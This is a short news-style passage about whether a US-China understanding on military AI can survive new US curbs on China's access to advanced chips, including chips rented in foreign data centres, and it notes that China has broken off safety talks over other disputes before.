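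The channel may still be fragile. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip curbs could test the détente, and China has broken off safety talks over other disputes before. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan.
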